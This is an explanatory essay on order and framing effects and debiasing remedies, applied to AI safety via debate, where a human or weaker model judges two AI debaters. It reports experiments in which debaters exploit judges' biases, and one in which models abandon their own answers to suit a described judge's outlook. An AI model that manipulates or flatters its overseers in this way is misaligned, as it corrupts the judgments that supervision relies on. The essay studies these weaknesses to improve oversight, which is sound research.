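# Consider-the-opposite, accountability and other remedies for order and framing effects in judgment

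## Order effects, framing effects and the judge of a debate

People often reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in a different order or read the same question in different words. Psychologists have studied these shifts for decades and tested remedies, such as asking people to imagine the opposite result or warning them that they will have to justify their answer. These remedies are called debiasing, a term for any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error or inconsistency in judgment. Some of the procedures work, some do little, and a few make a bias worse. Whether they work matters to AI safety research because one proposal for supervising very capable AI systems has two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge.

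### Order and wording

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the sequence in which people receive the same material. It is called a primacy effect when the earlier material has more influence and a recency effect when the later material does.

The best-known example of primacy comes from Solomon Asch's *Forming impressions of personality* (1946). Asch read 34 people a list of words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. Asch argued that the first words set a direction and listeners fit the later words to it, so "impulsive" sounds like a strength after "intelligent" and like a weakness after "envious". The effect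 may be smaller than Asch's results suggest, because FORRT's replication record for the paper includes a later study that found only a small primacy effect.

*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports a recency effect in a mock trial. In the larger of its two studies, 332 people read the evidence about a theft from a company safe. Guilty verdicts were about 25 percentage points more frequent when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first. German criminal procedure gives the defendant the last word, while the US federal rules let the prosecution answer the defence's closing argument. Earlier courtroom experiments had found primacy in some designs and recency in others, and Engel and colleagues declined to predict a direction. Anyone designing a procedure for hearing two sides likewise cannot assume that the first speaker, or the last,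 needs a handicap.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same options or facts in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first programme. A separate group of 155 students read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

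Since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, the two pairs of programmes are identical. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost affects their judgment less than the one before. On this account, saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, so people favour the sure option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600, so people favour the gamble. They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

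### Debate and why it rests on the judge

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of what the systems produce. This method works poorly when the work is too complicated for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems as a remedy. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system only for winning.

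"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration, but can follow this one line of dispute. If both debaters are strong and each picks its best available move, that line is evidence about all the lines they did not take.

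A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge might be able to decide. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Her opponent, Bob, names a half with a false count, Alice splits that half and counts again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only needs to add, subtract and check that number. In complexity theory, a judge limited to efficient computations can decide any problem in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take) if both debaters play perfectly.

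Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical claim. Whether it holds depends on the judge. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when the debaters could reveal six pixels, but a classifier has no moral sentiments and does not get attached to a first impression. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and noted that one can accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also questioned whether the claim holds where facts are not easy to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are more skilled than them at persuasion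 and deception.

The people who run a debate decide who speaks first, so they can control order, but the debaters choose the words. If judges prefer the sure option whenever they hear about lives saved, training a system for thousands of rounds against such judges would reward it for learning when to talk about lives saved.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater exposes the bias could reach better answers than anyone could alone, but one who readily accepts statements that reinforce the bias would reward debaters for making them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they admitted this was only an intuition. They said nobody knew on which side of the threshold people fall, and so called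 for experiments. AI systems of the time could not debate in natural language, so they proposed that humans play both debaters and the judge, which makes the study ordinary social science. Among the open questions they listed was whether practice, formal training or debiasing could make people better judges. They also noted that, because the goal is to build a working procedure, its designers can train, instruct or select the judges, which is an advantage over most psychology.

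Irving and Askell's questions are still open, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes them up in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, under the heading of systematic human error. AISI also asks for experiments on whether small changes in the input to an oversight method produce drastically different outputs. Swapping the order of the speakers or rewording the question would be such a change.

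### Bias without an answer key

A judgment is usually called biased when it misses the right answer in a consistent direction, so the definition needs a right answer. Researchers can supply one in a test by choosing questions that they can answer and the judge cannot, but debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise. In a post on the Alignment Forum, UK AISI sketched a debate protocol that tolerates judges who are wrong on some small fraction of questions, and a commenter asked how anyone could measure that fraction without ground truth. The reply was that more people, expertise and time will sometimes yield a more accurate answer to compare with. For a question of value, such as how much risk to impose on a few people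 for the benefit of many, even that comparison may not show which answer is right.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe another standard, invariance, which requires that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person making the choice would see them that way on reflection, so an outsider can apply the standard without knowing which option is best. Irving and Askell give an example from hiring, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers under names that sounded either White or African American, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Most people would agree that whether an applicant gets a call should not depend on the name, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved one.

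For a debate, invariance means that the verdict should not depend on who spoke first or on which of two equivalent wordings the question had. The order half of this has a simple measure:

*order gap = share of judges choosing side A when A speaks first − share choosing A when A speaks second*

A positive gap indicates primacy, and a negative gap indicates recency. In the mock trial, the gap was about −25 points with the prosecution as side A. The figures below are invented to show what the measure detects and misses.

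| Judges | Choose A when A is first | Choose A when A is second | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards the first speaker | 65% | 45% | +20 points |
| Lean towards the last speaker | 45% | 65% | −20 points |
| Weigh only the arguments | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Always say "yes", which is A's answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A judge who always says "yes" satisfies invariance but is useless. The disease problem raises the same difficulty less obviously. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would satisfy invariance if they translated every problem into one standard description before choosing. But if a group always translated into lives saved, presumably about 72 percent would choose the sure programme, and if it always translated into deaths, about 22 percent would. Both groups would be consistent, and invariance gives no reason to prefer either. Failing a test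 of invariance can therefore show that a judge is defective, but passing it doesn't show that the judge is good. A good judge must also change the verdict when the arguments change and do well on questions whose answers the experimenters know.

The measure also requires the same material in both orders, which a live debate does not provide. In the digit experiment, the honest player won 87.4 percent of the six-pixel games when moving first and 90.4 percent when moving second. That difference comes from the game, because the second player can respond to the first and the judge sees different pixels as a result. To isolate an order effect in the judge, an experimenter has to fix the speeches and swap their order, which is easy with opening statements but awkward with rebuttals.

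### Two kinds of comparison, and three ways to close a gap

Each student in the disease problem saw only one wording, so the comparison is between different people. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drop from 72 to 22 percent implies that at least half of such students would take the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, but it does not show which students would do so. Asch also tried a within-person comparison, in which the same person gets both versions. A new group of 24 people heard the unfavourable order, wrote a sketch of the person described, then heard the favourable order and wrote another. Fourteen said their impression had changed and ten said it had not. Some of those ten said they had waited for the whole list before forming any impression.

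Within-person comparisons show which people change their answers between versions, but they can mislead because people remember their first answer and may repeat it to look consistent, or may guess that the experimenter wants a difference and produce one. A judge normally hears a debate once, in one order, which is closer to a between-person comparison, where each participant sees only one version. A remedy that makes people consistent when they see both versions side by side may therefore do nothing for the judge.

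A gap can also shrink for different reasons. A remedy removes an order effect if each judge would now give the same verdict in either order. It overcorrects if the judge leans too far the other way, so that the gap reverses. This may have happened in the mock trial, where Engel and colleagues asked some participants halfway through which way they leaned. About 60 percent of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilt, against 12 percent of those who had seen only exculpating evidence. By the end the pattern had reversed, with predicted conviction rates of 33 percent for the first group and 58 percent for the second. Engel and colleagues interpret this as participants correcting for a lopsided start and call it comforting news for criminal policy. That seems premature, since the final verdicts still depended on the order. The reversal may also involve no deliberate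 correction, only the greater influence of the evidence that came last.

The third possibility is counterbalancing, which leaves the judges as they are and presents each order equally often, so that the effect largely cancels out over many verdicts. Any single verdict still depends on the order that judge happened to get. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, balanced speaking order in their detective-story debates, and judges were still right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, though the stories differed between the two positions.

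### The remedies

Psychologists have tried to remedy these effects by changing how the judge thinks. Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to ask how one would judge if the evidence had pointed the other way, or to list reasons one may be wrong. Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's judgment to someone else. Its effects vary with what the judge knows about the audience and when the judge learns they must justify the judgment. Suspending judgment means reaching no conclusion until all the material is in, as some of Asch's listeners did without being told to. Rethinking a question in the opposite frame means restating lives saved as lives lost, or the reverse, before choosing. Experimenters have also shown people that two of their own choices conflict and let them decide whether to revise either one. Finally, a judge can hear counterarguments from an opponent instead of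 having to invent them, as already happens in debate.

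## How speaking order sways judges of debates between AI systems

Liu and colleagues designed their detective-story experiment to test whether a debater's style of argument can win votes when the facts stay the same, not to study speaking order. They took four short mysteries with known solutions and had language models write debates in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side first laid out the facts that suited it, then made its accusation, then answered its opponent's. Neither side was allowed to invent evidence. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the original story, and said which side was accusing the real culprit. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a right answer.

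Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 in all. In an altered debate, one side kept returning to a fact from its opening (anchoring), relied on a logical fallacy, described ordinary facts in technical language, or added a further supporting reason to make its case look fuller (verbosity). The true and false sides used each of these four styles equally often, so Liu and colleagues could tell a shift towards the manipulated side from a shift towards the truth. They also showed the debates to six language models, and kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The results therefore concern manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and provide little evidence of how often debaters would find such manipulations by themselves.

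Overall, the styles shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single styles ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people judged each style. The verbosity result is hard to call a bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra relevant reason, and giving weight to it is not obviously a mistake.

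The raw percentages are less even than the pooled estimate suggests. Judges chose the first speaker 71 percent of the time in the plain debates, 67 percent when the first speaker used a manipulative style, and 50 percent when the second speaker did. Manipulation therefore seems to have helped the second speaker a lot and the first speaker not at all. This difference may be due to chance, because only 72 people judged the plain debates, or the first speaker may already have had most of the votes that a manipulative style could win.

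After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing a manipulation may lead people to discount it. The reverse is also possible, since someone who has just voted against a side may be quicker to call it biased. Those who identified the manipulated side found the culprit about as often as the rest (52 percent of the time against 51). Discounting that side would not have helped them, because it was telling the truth about half the time.

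### Four stories, one order each

Accuracy differed between the two speaking positions by about 22 points overall (63 against 41 percent) and by about 43 points in the plain debates (75 against 32 percent). Taken at face value, the larger gap would mean that speaking order mattered more than anything the debaters did with their style. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect and write that balancing the speaking order let them estimate it without confounding.

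However, Liu and colleagues balanced speaking order only across stories. In two stories the true side always spoke first, and in the other two it always spoke second, so comparing the orders also means comparing two different pairs of stories. The table shows what they report about each story.

| Story | Position of the true side | Full-story readers who blamed the culprit | Human judges who were right | Model verdicts that were right |
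|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |

The third column shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast against the two suspects in the debate. Those votes came from readers of the complete stories on a puzzle website. The human column covers the 242 participants whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed. The last column counts the verdicts of the six models used for screening, each of which judged all 68 debates.

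Much of the human order gap comes from the briefcase story, where fewer than a third of judges were right. The innocent suspect is a railway porter who forgets a passenger's name and gets flustered. This clears him in the solution, because the thief is a polished professional who would never get flustered. A judge who takes nervousness as a sign of guilt would get this case wrong in either order. In the necklace story, judges who relied on physical evidence, such as the culprit's heel marks in the carpet, were right 29 times out of 34, while the others were right 4 times out of 16. Differences between clues can evidently change accuracy by more than the order gap.

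The significance test also leaves open whether speaking order mattered. It gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats the 369 judges as independent evidence about order when there were only four stories. Even if order made no difference, choosing at random the two stories in which the true side spoke first would have picked the two that judges found easiest one time in six.

Some evidence suggests, however, that the briefcase and trophy stories were not simply harder. People who read the full stories did about as well on that pair as on the other, and the model judges did better on it. The models were right in 63 percent of their verdicts on that pair, where the true side spoke second, and 43 percent on the other, where it spoke first. This is almost exactly the reverse of the human result on the same debates, so the human judges struggled with debates that were not hard for every judge.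 People may have favoured the first speaker and the models the second, or people and models may just have responded differently to a flustered porter. We can't tell which from these figures, because the models' results mix order with story in the same way as the human ones.

Liu and colleagues report a second result on speaking order, which has the same weakness. Judges chose the manipulated side 67 percent of the time when it spoke first and 50 percent when it spoke second. Every story contributed to both figures, but within a story the first speaker always accused the same suspect. If the case against that suspect were stronger, the first speaker would win more often with or without a manipulative style. The 8.6-point shift is better supported because it compares debates about the same story with the same speaker going first.

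Rerunning the debates with the speaking order reversed could separate the effect of order from the effect of each side's story. The speeches should still make sense when swapped, because Liu and colleagues told the model to write each accusation without answering the opponent and to base each rebuttal on a fixed summary of the opponent's case. If a new group of judges read the reversed debates, differences between the stories would cancel out across the two groups, and any remaining gap would be an order effect. The current results are compatible with either a large primacy effect or none.

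### Second speakers on questions of value

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found an advantage in the opposite direction. Their debates were about questions with no answer key, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They started with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which none of their models changed its answer when the wording changed. The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

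Before the debates, Carro and colleagues asked each debater for its own answer to every question. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with that answer and asked which side the debater wanted to defend. For example, one model had put duty above retribution, and its judge was described as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their original answer for the one that suited the judge, but rarely did so when they were given no description of the judge. The described judges were fictional. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and played no character.

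In the sequential debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying. Each pair of models met 290 times in this format, so a judge indifferent to order would give the second speaker about 145 wins. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings. The exception was the pairing of o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76 percent of the debates, leaving less room for order to decide the outcome. With 290 debates, a win rate of roughly 56 percent is already significant at the usual level, so even a moderate advantage can produce a very clear statistical result.

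Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to a bias in the judge, which could easily arise because the second speaker has one more chance to attack and nobody can answer its final speech. But the design allows another explanation, because the opener picked its side and the second speaker had to defend the other. Since the opener often gave up its own original answer to please the imaginary judge, the second speaker often ended up defending that answer. The real judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 86 percent of the sequential debates, regardless of who argued for it, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If those beliefs resembled the debaters' own, the second speaker would tend to win because it had the side the judge already agreed with.

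Carro and colleagues ran each match again with the other model opening, and argue that this removes effects of how sides were allotted. The rerun makes the comparison between models fairer, but the new opener picked its side in the same way, so the second speaker still defended the leftover answer. They also found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, and present this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This finding is also open to doubt, because a judge that shares the models' beliefs would produce the same pattern without weighing the arguments.

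### Speaking in turn and speaking at once

The alternative to taking turns is simultaneous debate, in which both debaters write each round's speech at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, so both have the same chances to reply. The judge still reads one speech before the other, but an experimenter can swap the order of the two speeches in a round without putting a reply before the argument it answers.

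Carro and colleagues ran sequential and simultaneous debates with the same questions and models. They scored the debaters with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to about a 64 percent chance of winning. The strongest debater, o3, scored almost the same in both formats, with 108 in sequential debates and 111 in simultaneous ones. Claude Sonnet 4 came second in both, with 6 and 13. GPT-4o rose from −60 to −35 when the debaters spoke at once, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from −54 to −88, so the two weakest debaters changed places. The questions had no answer key, so we can't tell which format produced better verdicts.

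In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the formats on questions with known answers, using older models as debaters and judges. They found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy, and concluded that the second speaker's extra chance to reply was unimportant. Yet the judges often favoured one position over the other, and more so in debate than in consultancy or when answering alone. Such a preference largely cancels out of the average accuracy when the true answer comes first half the time, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that speaking second brings no advantage.

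Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) cited the result on second speakers as their reason for using simultaneous debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an experiment with 507 human participants. They swapped the speeches within each round to balance the order. This precaution makes sense even if the second-speaker advantage is an artefact, because it does not require knowing which speaker the judge favours. Judges who read one of these debates and answered alone improved from 41 to 58 percent correct.

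### Why the direction matters

Other experiments with language models have found that going first helps, though in debates without a separate judge. *When Order Matters (2026)* had groups of stronger and weaker models speak in sequence and then choose an answer by majority vote. When the strong model spoke last instead of first, it had less influence and the group was less accurate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate (2025)* tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, every agent leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican had opened and further left if the Democrat had, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In both experiments the later speakers were also the ones changing their minds, so an early statement could influence everything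 said after it. The results may therefore not apply to a judge who only reads the finished transcript.

The human participants in Engel and colleagues' mock trial gave more weight to the evidence that came last, so a designer cannot assume that people favour the first speaker and models the second. The experiments differ in their judges, their questions, and whether the second speaker could reply to the first, and none varied these factors one at a time.

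Correcting verdicts for an average order bias can increase a particular judge's bias. Across all the detective debates, judges chose the first speaker about 61 percent of the time, so a designer might add 11 percentage points to the second speaker's chance of winning to bring the two sides level. If the next judge is a model that already picks the second speaker 56 percent of the time, the correction raises that to 67 percent. The designer would see accuracy fall on factual questions with known answers, but would have no such warning on moral questions. A correction for order is only safe if the designer has measured the order gap with the judges and kind of question that the debate will use, and with the same speeches in both orders.

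## The capital punishment experiment and the instruction to consider the opposite

Psychologists have also looked for remedies that change how the judge thinks about the evidence, so that nobody has to measure the judge's bias first. The best known is the instruction to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested it on people who already supported or opposed the death penalty.

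### Reversing the result of a study

The experiment followed an earlier one by Lord, Ross and Lepper, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one that seemed to confirm the reader's belief and one that seemed to contradict it. Both groups found the study that supported their own side more convincing and its methods better. Psychologists call this tendency to judge new evidence by whether it agrees with what one already thinks biased assimilation.

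In the 1984 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty again read studies with mixed results. The researchers gave one group no special instruction and told a second to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told a third to ask themselves whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its result had been reversed. Suppose a supporter in the third group reads a study that found no deterrent effect and wants to dismiss it because it covered only a few states. The supporter has to consider whether the small number of states would have bothered them if the study had found that murders fell.

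Asking readers to imagine the opposite result reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. The instruction has readers test their own judgments for invariance, since the quality of a study's method should not depend on which side its result supports. Some of what it corrects may be reasonable, because a person with good reason to expect a deterrent effect also has some reason to suspect a mistake in a study that finds none. That justifies doubting the result, but not criticising a sampling method that the person would have accepted in a study that found the effect.

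The second experiment looked at how people check their impressions of someone's personality. People tend to ask questions whose answers will fit the impression. Someone who wants to know whether a stranger is outgoing might ask what the stranger enjoys about parties, and even a shy person can give an answer that sounds outgoing. Telling participants to consider the opposite again worked better than telling them to be fair. Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across the two experiments, so they tested each instruction on a fairly small group.

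*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025) reports a similar benefit in a classic puzzle where people see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and have to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and then try only triples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, so they never find out that the rule is any three rising numbers. People trained to think in opposites found the rule significantly more often.

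Participants in the 1984 study may have been giving the experimenters what they wanted. Lord and colleagues point out that the instruction to be fair put more pressure of this kind on participants, yet reduced bias less. This is a good but incomplete answer, because asking people to imagine the reversed result also shows them exactly which inconsistency the experimenter is looking for. Lord and colleagues also tried changing the materials so that the opposite possibility was easier to notice, without telling anyone to think about it. This method is less open to the objection, and it also reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

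The size of the problem is also in some doubt. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes two ways people's views can change after they read mixed evidence. People with a moderate view can move to an extreme one, and people with no view can form a moderate one. The first kind of change occurred but was infrequent. People may therefore rate studies unfairly without ending up much further apart.

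### Why trying to be fair was not enough

Lord and colleagues trace several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure they say Francis Bacon noticed first. Even a reader who is trying hard to be fair can miss these possibilities. The flaws they find in the study that opposes their view may well be real, so they feel fair without ever looking for similar flaws in the study that supports it.

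*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) gives a more detailed account of how this happens. The researchers studied anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered. In the original demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and the average estimate was 45 percent among those who had considered 65 percent and 25 percent among those who had considered 10 percent.

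Mussweiler and colleagues propose that people compare a number with the truth by testing whether the two could be equal. Someone who is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks would consider whether it might cost exactly that, and think of Mercedes and BMW. These cars would then come to mind more easily than cheaper ones when the person makes an estimate. Similarly, a supporter of the death penalty who tests the idea that executions deter murder might recall mainly what fits it.

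If this account is right, extra effort will not help much, because people will work harder on a one-sided set of facts. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Wilson and others in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning that described the effect and its direction reduced anchoring. To correct an estimate deliberately, people need to want accuracy, know that something is distorting their judgment, and know the direction and size of the distortion. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that considering the opposite requires only the first two, since new facts come to mind and change the estimate without any calculation.

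### Sixty car experts and a ten-year-old Opel

Mussweiler and colleagues tested this in garages and car dealerships. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked an expert whether a dent was still worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000. The expert said whether this was too high or too low and then estimated the car's value. With half of the 60 experts, the experimenter first mentioned a friend who thought the suggested price was too high (or too low, if he had suggested 2,800) and asked for arguments against that price.

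| Price suggested | Average estimate, no further question | Average estimate after arguing against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Without the extra question, the suggested price changed the experts' average estimate by more than 1,000 marks, even though they were experienced and standing beside the car. Arguing against the price reduced the difference by two thirds, to 347 marks. The remaining difference could be due to chance, as each average comes from only 15 experts.

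This is the most lifelike test of the remedy, but the experts who argued against the price had also just heard that a friend of the customer disagreed with it, and the others had not. That second opinion could have changed their estimates without any thinking about reasons. Mussweiler and colleagues consider another explanation, that experts were being polite about the customer's price until he asked for objections. They argue against this because the question also raised estimates after the low price, and nobody would be offended to hear that his car was worth more than he thought. They add that experts who gave more reasons against the high price tended to give lower estimates, though this correlation was weak and there was no matching pattern for the low price.

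The experts became more consistent but not clearly more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks for someone selling to a dealer and 4,500 for someone buying from one. After the high price, the average estimate was within this range, but it fell below the range when the experts argued against the price. After the low price, arguing against it moved the average closer to the range but not into it. If the question had no known correct answer, only the gain in consistency would have been visible.

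*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) reports a more recent experiment with weaker effects. People rated a supplier after a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their rating of its costs from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated likelihood of using it again from 74 to 68 percent, but barely changed their rating of its service. The first two effects were about a third of a standard deviation and were significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

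### When the reasons push too far

A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues suggests that listing reasons may have a simpler effect than removing a bias. They asked 31 students to estimate two probabilities: that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. Each student first compared one probability with 80 percent and the other with 20 percent, and was told that these numbers had been picked at random. Before estimating, some students listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three why it would not, and some listed none. The table gives the average estimates in standard deviations above or below each question's average.

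| Number considered first | No reasons | Three reasons for | Three reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | +0.37 | +0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20 percent | −0.39 | +0.12 | −0.67 |

Listing reasons for the event raised estimates by about half a standard deviation, whether the anchor was high or low. Listing reasons against it lowered estimates in both cases, somewhat more when the anchor was high. Mussweiler and colleagues conclude that the reasons and the anchor had separate, additive effects. They find this encouraging because it means that listing reasons works even when the anchor is random and politeness plays no part.

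The same figures also suggest that the remedy can overcorrect. Students who considered 80 percent and then argued against the event ended at −0.26, while students who considered 20 percent and then argued for it ended at +0.12. If everyone had argued against the number they started with, the high number would have produced the lower estimates, and the original difference of 0.76 would have become a difference of 0.38 in the opposite direction. The exact sizes are unreliable because each cell had only ten or eleven students. But if reasons simply shift a judgment in the direction they support, they will cancel a bias only when the shift happens to be the same size as the bias. This weakens the argument that the remedy works without anyone knowing how large the bias is. Mussweiler and colleagues themselves note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment when there was no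 bias to correct.

### How many reasons, and against what

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had studied overconfidence, in which people are right less often than they expect to be. People chose between two answers to a general knowledge question, gave a reason, and said how likely they were to be right. Their confidence judgments improved when they thought of a reason against the chosen answer, but not when they thought of a reason for it. The result fits the idea that people have already thought of the supporting reasons by the time they choose.

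Asking for more reasons can undo the benefit of considering the opposite. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker showed this for hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along how things would turn out. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), they asked people to list either two or ten ways in which a historical event could have ended differently. Ten were hard to find, and people who struggled came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives. The car experts could stop whenever they ran out of objections, which may be why those who gave more moved further from the suggested price. A judge who must list a fixed number of objections could end up more confident in the original judgment.

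Edward Hirt and Keith Markman concluded in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) that people can consider any plausible alternative, not only the opposite. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe an experiment in which people read data showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter. Some then had to explain why cautious people might make better firefighters. Others explained this and a second possibility, for instance that risk-taking makes no difference. The second group described the data more accurately. A follow-up found no benefit when the second possibility was hard to believe. Being able to use any plausible alternative helps with questions that have no clear opposite, such as which of several policies is best.

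An experiment by O'Brien, reviewed by Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, found the opposite. Participants formed a theory about who had committed a crime. Asking them to find evidence against their theory reduced bias, but asking them to come up with other theories did not. This result is compatible with Hirt and Markman's if an alternative only helps once people work out how it could be true. Hirt and Markman's participants had to explain the alternatives they considered, whereas someone can name a second suspect and still believe the first is guilty.

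### Verdicts of guilt

A debate ends in a verdict, so experiments on guilt are the closest to what a judge of a debate would do. They support the remedy less than the work on estimates does. In *Accountability in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Horselenberg and colleagues, 2022), 173 people decided whether the defendant in a murder case was guilty. Some had to justify their decision, some had to explain how they reached it, and some received an instruction based on falsification, the principle of looking for evidence that would prove one wrong. A control group received none of these instructions.

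People in the falsification group and people who set out their reasoning used more of the evidence that pointed to innocence, but people who justified their decision did not. The groups did not differ significantly in how guilty they thought the defendant was. People who used more of the exonerating evidence were more likely to acquit, but this does not show that the evidence changed their minds, because someone who has already decided to acquit will naturally mention it. Maegherman and colleagues add that the evidence people consider may differ from the evidence they cite when explaining a decision.

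Lenz and colleagues ran a larger test with 293 current and future German police officers. They used a real case from the Netherlands, in which an innocent man was convicted of attacking two children in a park in Schiedam. He had confessed, and his history made him look suspicious. The officers read about the case and gave a first analysis, either by naming the most likely suspect or by describing two ways the events could have unfolded. They then learned that the man could not have reached the park before 17:27, which left him at most seven minutes to commit the crime. Half of the officers listed ways the new evidence supported their first analysis, and the other half listed ways it contradicted that analysis.

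The instructions made no difference to how guilty the officers thought the man was. The average ratings in the four groups were all between 42 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. But officers who had looked for contradictions were more likely to propose steps that would test an assumption, such as asking colleagues when the suspect had left work. That effect disappeared when Lenz and colleagues left out the officers who had not followed the instructions. The two people who coded the proposed steps also often disagreed about how to classify them.

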